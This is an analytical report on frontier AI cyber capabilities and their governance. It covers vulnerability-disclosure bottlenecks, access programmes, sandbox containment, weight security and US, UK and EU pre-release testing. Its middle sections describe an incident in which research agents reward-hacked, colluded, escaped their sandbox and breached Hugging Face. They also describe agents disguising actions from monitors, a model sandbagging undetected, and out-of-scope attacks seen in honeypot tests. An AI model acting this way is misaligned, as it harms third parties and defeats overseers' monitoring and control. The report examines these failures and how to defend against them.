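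These figures suggest two separate bottlenecks. About nine in ten flaws hadn't been reported to the people who could fix them, which points to a shortage of people to check and report flaws. If 10% had been disclosed and under 1% fixed, fewer than one in ten of the disclosed flaws had a patch, which points to a shortage of maintainers' time. Hiring more reviewers would ease the first shortage but give maintainers even more flaws to fix.

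The backlog is itself dangerous, because a thief who copied it would have zero-days without needing a capable model to find them. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them.

Companies can fix flaws in their own code faster because they don't have to report them to an outside maintainer and wait. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That number isn't directly comparable with the 75 open-source patches, which covered only serious flaws.

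Anthropic's response for open-source software was OSS Scanner, a free service launched on 8 October for projects that meet its criteria and choose to join. The model writes the reports and sends them without a human check, which removes the wait for a reviewer but leaves the checking to maintainers. Anthropic argues that its reports have improved greatly since the start of the year. At the accuracy measured in May, about 9 of every 100 reports of serious flaws would be false alarms, which maintainers who asked for the reports may tolerate. The service would help more if each report came with a tested patch, because writing and testing patches takes most of the maintainers' time once a flaw is confirmed.

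### The dispute over severity

Maintainers use severity ratings to decide which flaws to repair first. Garrity found that Mythos rated about 90% of its discoveries as high severity, while maintainers gave closer to 60% that rating, which suggests that the model overstates severity.

Anthropic's data show the same tendency. People checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They kept that rating for 62%, judged 28% to be real but less serious, and found that 9% were not flaws. The model had rated only 27% of the scan's 23,019 findings as high or critical, so Garrity's 90% can't describe everything the model found. It probably describes a selection, such as the flaws that people had considered worth reporting.

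A maintainer may also have reasons to rate a flaw too low, since a high rating brings pressure to repair it quickly. Outside reviewers have less reason to do so, and their 62% is close to the maintainers' figure, so most of the gap is probably the model's error. If a volunteer has time to repair five flaws this month and the model marks ten as urgent when only six are, she may spend that time on the wrong ones. The model's ratings also inflate headline totals, so the partners' 10,000 may be too high.

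### Who is left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number. A regional clinic has no chance of qualifying under a test of whether an attack could affect 100 million people, even though cheaper attacks have increased the clinic's risk.

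The clinic can benefit indirectly when large suppliers have access, because a supplier's patch protects everyone who installs it. This is a good reason to start with suppliers, but their patches do not help with software made specially for the clinic or with old machines that no longer receive updates. OpenAI has tried to reach smaller organisations through the security companies they already employ. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that builds OpenAI's models into those companies' products. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

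Excluded organisations also have other tools. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model it tested. At least one of those models therefore found each of the remaining bugs. If those models are on general sale, both attackers and banks without Mythos can use them to find many of the bugs Mythos would find.

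Countries as well as companies have complained. At the urging of US officials, large American banks began testing Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, while European banks had no access. In June the terms of access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were still being negotiated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank.

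Excluding some defenders from a restricted model can prompt other companies to build alternatives, which shortens the lead that the restriction is meant to protect. Bloomberg News reported in May that the French company Mistral had begun developing its own model for banks that lacked Mythos. A second capable model for defenders may help European banks, but it is also another model that somebody could steal or misuse.

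A deeper complaint is that private companies are deciding whose systems get protection first. Anthropic set and applied the criteria for Glasswing, and it sells products to some of the organisations it selects. A public body would usually have to publish its rules and give reasons for a refusal. The companies can reply that somebody had to choose quickly, that no public body was ready to, and that giving the model to everyone would have given it to attackers at the same time. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access even though European banks were among those left out.

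That defence is less convincing now than it was in April. An emergency can justify a company choosing fifty partners in private, but the programmes have become a regular way of selling powerful models, and there has been time to agree on public criteria. Anthropic consulted the US government before the June expansion, which brought some public judgement into the decision, but from only one country.

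Some security researchers told TechCrunch that Daybreak Blue's limits on admitted users put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Anyone can download these models without approval. OpenAI's own figure of 2.0% supports the researchers' objection for advanced requests. OpenAI can answer that such work belongs in Red, but a researcher who needs one working exploit to convince a sceptical maintainer would then have to apply for a second approval.

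## Containing models during training and testing

Vetting controls who can use a finished model, but the developer runs the model for months before any customer applies. During this time the model has tools, a large computing budget and, in capability tests, few or no cyber safeguards. Its safety training may also be incomplete.

Much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. This can teach a model to cheat, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model has to find the string hidden in the library program's loan records, but the evaluator has installed the patched version by mistake, so the intended solution doesn't work. The model scores nothing if it gives up, but gets full marks if it finds the string on the evaluator's own computer. Training then makes it more likely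 to search there next time. A model with strong cyber skills can search in places its developer thought it could not reach, including other companies' systems.

Developers rely on training a model to keep to its task and on running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach if the training fails. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models were both, and their sandbox failed to contain them.

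### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws, to measure how well its models could write exploits. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. An internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the incident. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. Sol played a smaller part.

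The tests launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents took part in the attack.

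OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that the agents ran code on 41 of the server workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They obtained internal credentials, copied four private code repositories and some private test data, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines managed together. They went from controlling one worker to parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that four other services were affected.

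The agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access there. That model was in the same family as Astra, but Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
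|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of the activity at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrative control of a shared internal service | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
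| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI investigated a new alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July |

The decision of 27 June is the most revealing, because staff had already linked the suspicious activity to the test. An alert from a hacking test is easy to dismiss, since the agents are supposed to be hacking something. OpenAI also said that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. They therefore treated the outage as a fault in one service, and agents found another way out within a day of the restart.

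Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same event.

### What drove the agents

Some of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR likewise found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with an impossible task.

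The longer an agent could reason about a task, the more likely it was to join the others, and OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. More reasoning time makes capability tests more accurate, but it also gives a model more opportunity to test the limits of its environment, so evaluators who allow it need stronger containment.

Training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In one case an agent copied the answer it was supposed to work out and received full credit. During part of the training, agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet, so the model may have learned to expect both.

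OpenAI attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That may fairly describe the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits the underlying behaviour less well. The agents had started to communicate and to reach the internet in May, and OpenAI's review shows that training was making such behaviour more frequent or more serious.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the tasks, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the automatic scorer. They could already produce the hidden flags that counted as answers, but expected the scorer to reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task.

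If METR is right, the agents were looking for something other than answer keys, so keeping the keys off the internet would not have prevented the attack. Removing impossible tasks would have helped under either explanation, though evaluators often can't tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable.

The two organisations also differ on how well the agents hid their actions. METR found that agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

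METR's investigation was independent but limited. Three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they found the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

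OpenAI had also excluded the earlier incidents during training from the investigation, so the explanation that training rewarded the behaviour rests on OpenAI's account alone. METR has since called for independent researchers to investigate such causes and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

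### Misconfigured tests elsewhere

Other developers' models also got out of their test environments. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic had misconfigured the environments. In one case, harmful software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

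A misconfigured test can cause a breach even if the model is trying to follow its instructions. Suppose an evaluator tells a model to attack a fictional company but accidentally leaves the test connected to the internet. If a real company has a similar name, the model may attack that company instead. Training the model to stay within its task would do little to prevent this, because the model would have misidentified its target. A properly isolated network would prevent both this mistake and deliberate cheating.

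### Isolation and monitoring after July

OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the physical machine they run on. Two independent sets of controls restrict their network connections, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Technical controls are also meant to stop a compromised service from changing those restrictions. In July, agents had escaped through flaws in a single service that many tests shared. The new arrangement is designed so that one such flaw would no longer be enough to let agents escape.

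OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the training and testing of its frontier models. Previously, the monitoring had mostly covered staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts go to someone on call day and night, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Staff let the 27 June test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed a positive reason to continue.

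According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about their attempts at deception. It is weaker evidence that monitoring would catch Astra, which is less likely to reveal such plans in its reasoning. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. A developer that relied on those tests could underestimate the model's cyber skills.

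OpenAI now requires a new model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally. The company has also begun setting thresholds for intervening in a training run when a model misbehaves, including some that trigger immediate containment.

In a test after the incident, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise the systems around ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, there would have been about seven. Even a few could be a problem if they can recruit others. One agent set up the message board on which the others planned the attack, and more than 50 joined it within a few hours. Keeping agents from communicating is therefore valuable even when few of them misbehave.

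### The pauses and the restart

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI said the pause did not stop all research.

On 20 September another research model got limited access to the internet because of a configuration error. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

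The models now train without internet access, in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". This is stricter than the plan OpenAI published in August, which allowed some high-risk work to use a controlled copy of internet material. OpenAI also improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

To test the new defences, OpenAI instructed teams of agents to try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before restarting. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the exercise also helped its other users.

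In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had found no way onto the internet that was both trivial for agents to use and invisible to its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. If agents used the easy route, OpenAI would depend on staff stopping them before they did any harm.

OpenAI set the conditions for restarting training and decided for itself when it had met them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year, including one that could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training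 after security overhaul* (2026).

By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these incidents may have been too minor to count as break-ins, but the notifications show that the Hugging Face attack was part of a much wider problem.

Eleven days was long enough to close known routes out of the sandbox, but changing what training had taught the models probably takes longer. On 28 September, during the pause, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably keep to the systems and actions its user had permitted. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead.

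### Tests of staying within scope

A honeypot test checks whether a model will exceed its permission by placing a tempting but forbidden target near the task. After the July incident, OpenAI built such a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. The model could try to solve its task or attack the security systems around it. The safeguards recorded the model's actions but did not intervene.

OpenAI used another honeypot based on ExploitGym to test GPT-6 Cyber before its release in November. In September, AISI published a third set of results, from a fully simulated environment. It measured how often models, without being asked, completed a supply-chain attack. Such an attack tampers with software that other people install. The Next Web reported that AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

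| Test | What it counted | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Attempts to reach forbidden targets | GPT-5.6 Sol: 56% | GPT-6 Astra: none |
| OpenAI, November | Runs in which the model went out of bounds | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 5.51% | GPT-6 Cyber: 0.07% |
| AISI, September | Completed attacks on targets outside the task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |

The November figures in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* are for runs without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds at deployment. With those instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds every time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

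OpenAI's two tests counted different things, so their results are not directly comparable. For the September test, OpenAI chose the hardest tasks because they were the most likely to tempt a model to cheat, and it counted attempts to reach a target. In November it counted whether the model exploited an out-of-scope service. Sol's 56% and GPT-5.6 Cyber's 5.51% therefore do not show that the cyber model was ten times as well behaved. Each test is useful mainly for comparing the two models that took it, and in both tests the newer model did much better.

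AISI's result points the other way, and greater ability may explain part of the difference. AISI counted completed attacks, which depend on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often it succeeds. Suppose an older model attempts a forbidden attack in 60% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6% of runs. A newer model that attempts one in only 40% of runs but succeeds in 75% of those attempts would complete an attack in 30% of runs.

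Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's test but completed attacks in 29.2% of AISI's runs, a difference that greater ability cannot explain. AISI had an earlier version of the model, and OpenAI may have improved it before release. The tests also used different situations. OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face incident and had since trained its models to avoid that sort of behaviour. A model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to respect the limits of every task. Both results can therefore be accurate, and together they suggest that a clean score in one honeypot is not good evidence of how a model will behave in a different situation.

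A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. OpenAI is still worried about this and tries to make its tests realistic, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language report that draws on The Verge. A honeypot based on the Hugging Face incident may be especially easy to recognise, because hundreds of articles about the incident could be in a later model's training data.

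OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of its coding software, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. These everyday tasks are less likely than honeypots to look like tests. But if the flags came partly from the models' written reasoning, Astra would have received fewer simply because it puts less incriminating information there.

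The risk also depends on the number of runs. A model that goes out of bounds in 0.07% of runs has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent runs (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50%). At a rate of 5.51%, it would almost certainly do so within 100 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, so even GPT-6 Cyber would need a sandbox in tests of that size.

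Similarly, a result of zero does not rule out a low rate of attempts. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many honeypot runs Astra completed. If there were 300, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 1%, by the same calculation that gives a lower bound on the price of a jailbreak.

### Protecting the model's weights

A developer also has to stop people from stealing the model's weights, or parameters. The developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring do not cover a stolen copy. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can remove them by retraining it.

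The best-known scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company should be able to withstand:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: criminal groups and dishonest insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by leading state intelligence services or similar organisations.
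- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of these organisations.

The scale measures which attackers a company can keep out, so two companies can reach the same level with different technology. The difference between levels 4 and 5 depends largely on how much a state wants the model. A model with exceptional cyber skills is a more attractive target, so its developer may need to protect it more heavily even if the developer's rivals have not changed.

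OpenAI's Critical threshold requires security controls that meet a matching standard. OpenAI says it has introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypts the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights. Its safety overview does not give the RAND level these measures reach, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would stop a state intelligence service. Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless without the key, but the weights must be decrypted to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine running it may be able to copy them.

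Model weights are somewhat harder to steal because they are large. If a model takes up one terabyte and the developer limits outgoing traffic from its research network to one megabyte a second, copying the whole model would take more than 11 days. OpenAI's new network controls check for unusually large transfers as well as known signs of theft, so an intruder would have to avoid detection throughout. The controls protect small secrets much less well, because a password or a short description of a flaw could be sent out in a moment.

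A developer that wants protection against insiders, which RAND places at level 3, now has to guard against its own models as well as its staff. An agent in training starts inside the company, as an employee would, and doesn't have to break in first like an outside thief. In July, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. During the response, OpenAI locked down the weights of the research models involved, moved their checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys.

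## How governments test models before release

Developers can test their models on simulated networks, but they lack access to the networks that governments most want to protect. Some governments therefore test frontier models themselves, often before release. They run many of the same kinds of tests as developers but use the results to make different decisions.

### What a state needs to know

A company's threshold usually refers to a type of attacker, such as a novice or a well-resourced expert, but a government wants to know which of its actual adversaries would gain from the model. For example, its intelligence agencies might know that one hostile service has thousands of stolen passwords but hardly anyone who can write exploits, while another has plenty of exploit writers. A model that writes exploits would help the first service far more, but the developer probably wouldn't know this.

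A government also has to know which national systems are exposed. A developer would count a model breaking into one make of pump controller as a single success on a benchmark, but a government would treat it as an emergency if it knew that the controller ran a third of the country's waterworks and would take two years to replace.

The comparison with rivals' models affects what a government should do about a dangerous result. If foreign developers are four months behind, defenders lose a quarter of their head start when a new model is held back from everyone for a month. Holding it back protects very little if a foreign company has already released an equally capable model.

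A government that tests a model may also want to use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government networks and spies on foreign ones, and a model with strong cyber skills could help with both. If the NSA found a flaw in a widely used router while testing a model, it could report the flaw so that everyone could install a patch, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. This is a different conflict of interest from the commercial ones companies have when they assess their own models.

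### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, the American testing centre that became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, works through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted. Meta and Amazon, which both have their own cyber thresholds, were not among the five.

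CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is in the Commerce Department. Under the arrangement that NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes, a developer gives CAISI a model before public release, frequently with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, gives feedback. CAISI can also assess models after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

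The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could compare the flaws a model finds with those only the government knows about, or run the model against a copy of a secret network. Doing either on a company's ordinary servers would expose classified information.

If a test finds a problem, CAISI can tell the developer, and NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". NIST's announcement doesn't mention any power to delay or block a release.

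### The executive order of June 2026

Mythos Preview intensified a disagreement inside the administration between officials who worried about the security risks of such models and others who did not want to slow American companies down. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* adds that President Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns about competitiveness. He signed the final version on 2 June.

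The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities and 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The table shows who is responsible for each part. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| Step | Who runs it | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
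| Classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | A threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" |
| Designation | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | A decision on whether a particular model is above the threshold |
| Early access for up to 30 days | The developer, if it chooses to take part | Government testing before other trusted partners get the model |
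| Choice of trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Early access for organisations that can strengthen critical infrastructure |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | The Treasury, working with the NSA, CISA and willing companies | Confirmed flaws, priorities for repair and distribution of patches |

The 30 days of government access come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. If the process had existed in the spring and Anthropic had participated fully, the government could have had access to Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Scheduling 30 days of access to GPT-6 Astra would have been harder, because OpenAI released the model 28 days after deciding, on 6 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. The order permits shorter access, but a developer that waits for worrying results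 before contacting the government may have to choose between a rushed test and a delayed release.

The threshold is set through a classified process. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA's threshold is higher or lower than OpenAI's Critical level, or whether the NSA applies it the same way to different companies' models.

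The order also creates no penalty for a bad result. A designation can lead to early access and a joint choice of partners, but under the order's text, this part may not be read as a mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme. That limit applies only to the process in the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, a separate government order on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Volunteering for testing therefore does not guarantee that the government will not restrict a developer's model by other means.

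Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the process, through the director of NIST. It does not require the NSA's director to consult the department about a designation.

### What stopped being public

Within about a week of the signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Journal also reported that the White House had earlier told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three new agreements. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

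The halt seems to cover only assessments of particular models, since in October the centre joined the NSA and CISA in publishing guidance on control incidents. But a bank or a hospital would need those assessments to judge how dangerous a new model is. In August Congress began to ask why the assessments had stopped.

The voluntary testing framework is also secret. A White House official said that agencies had completed it by the 1 August deadline and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 10 September it was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The public knew what Trump had told the agencies to design, but not which companies had joined, how long the tests usually last, or what the government asks for when a model's results are alarming.

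### The September accord and the position in December

On 29 September Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

The accord is one page long. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised four layers of control:

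- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both

None of these gives a government tester access to a model, so the accord did not change the process set up in June. But it does cover a period that pre-release testing misses. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so an agency that tests only models due for release might never have seen it.

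The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said its first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study three sets of risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The Force's report is due within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. Its reported charter proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get past safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

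Based on these texts, American pre-release testing was still voluntary in early December 2026. The June order disclaims any licensing power, and the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. According to Crowell & Moring, states have gone further by requiring transparency plans and incident reports, and Illinois requires safety audits. These requirements do not give a national-security agency access to a model.

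### Senator Warner's statement about the NSA

Mark Warner, a Democrat and the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of its classified systems in hours. His committee oversees the intelligence agencies, so he was well placed to receive such a briefing. But his statement is a secondhand summary rather than a test result, and secrecy makes the claim hard to judge.

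The summary could describe different events. Breaking into a system might mean taking full control of it or gaining only one employee's access. Breaching twenty systems might have taken twenty separate attacks, or one attack on a login server they all share. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet, so NSA staff probably gave the model a starting point inside. The speed would also be less significant if nobody was trying to stop the model.

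Published findings from specialists give reasons to doubt the broadest reading of Warner's account. In April, Mythos Preview took over AISI's small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, and the NCSC did not accept even the much stronger Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably defeat hardened organisations. If Warner's account is accurate, the NSA's systems may have been easier to attack than expected, or its testers may have given the model better information than an outsider would have. Some qualifications may also have been lost between the test and the statement.

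A narrower form of the claim is still plausible, because Mythos Preview found serious flaws in a great deal of well-maintained software, and secret networks run much of the same software as other networks. The NSA could make the claim far more useful, without revealing any flaws, by stating where the model started, what counted as success and whether defenders were active.

### Measurement and advice in the United Kingdom

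Britain divides the work between two bodies. AISI runs the tests and publishes success rates, costs and the weaknesses of its own set-up. The NCSC helps with technical questions, such as the security design of Zero Energy, and then publishes advice for organisations based on the results.

The division lets readers tell measurement from judgement. For example, someone who thinks the NCSC's Peter Haigh was too pessimistic about British company networks can dispute his inference without disputing AISI's test.

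AISI is little better placed than CAISI to affect a release, because it depends on developers for access and cannot forbid them to launch a model. It finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model, and published the results two weeks after the release. Four days leaves little time to change a model or its safeguards. Defenders learned how capable the model was only after customers had it, though a public warning before the safeguards were ready might have helped attackers more than defenders.

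Government laboratories also have to contain the models they test. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. A similar escape could do more damage if an agency runs a model with its safeguards off next to classified systems.

### Legal duties in the European Union

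The EU's AI Act makes a model's provider responsible for assessing it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model itself with adequate cybersecurity.

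The July 2025 code of practice, which sets out a way to comply with the Act, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence covers enabling attacks by people who could not otherwise carry them out and making attacks more damaging, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act.

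Signatories send a report on each such model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release. If the Commission has serious concerns, the Act lets it evaluate the model itself, call for measures to reduce the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine began in August 2026.

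On paper, a bad test result can have heavier consequences in the EU than under the American order or AISI's arrangements. But the AI Act leaves national security to the member states, and a provider can comply without knowing which hostile intelligence services lack exploit writers or which waterworks use a vulnerable controller. European security agencies would still have to find that out themselves.

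### Secrecy, participation and control

Officials have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed assessment could show attackers which model works best against each kind of target. Companies may also share less if they fear the information will be published, which is why Meserole asked for clear rules on when the government may disclose what developers voluntarily tell it. He advised building on existing channels, including CAISI, because trusted relationships work faster than new institutions.

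Secret results are little use to a local water company, though, and outsiders cannot correct mistakes in a test they have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Mistakes are likely, and Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, points out that a tester who checks only the final outcome can miss a serious error along the way. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A similar fault in a classified benchmark could determine which models the NSA designates without anyone outside knowing. Agencies can disclose part of their results, as AISI does when it publishes success rates and limitations but not the attacks.

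The dispute over voluntary testing is about whether companies would still cooperate when they have the most to lose. So far the voluntary approach has produced five agreements and dozens of evaluations, and it avoids the delays that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, feared from overzealous testing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the administration's strategy lacks the lasting authority that only Congress can give. The June order would not stop a company racing a rival from withdrawing from testing or handing over a model too late for the result to matter.

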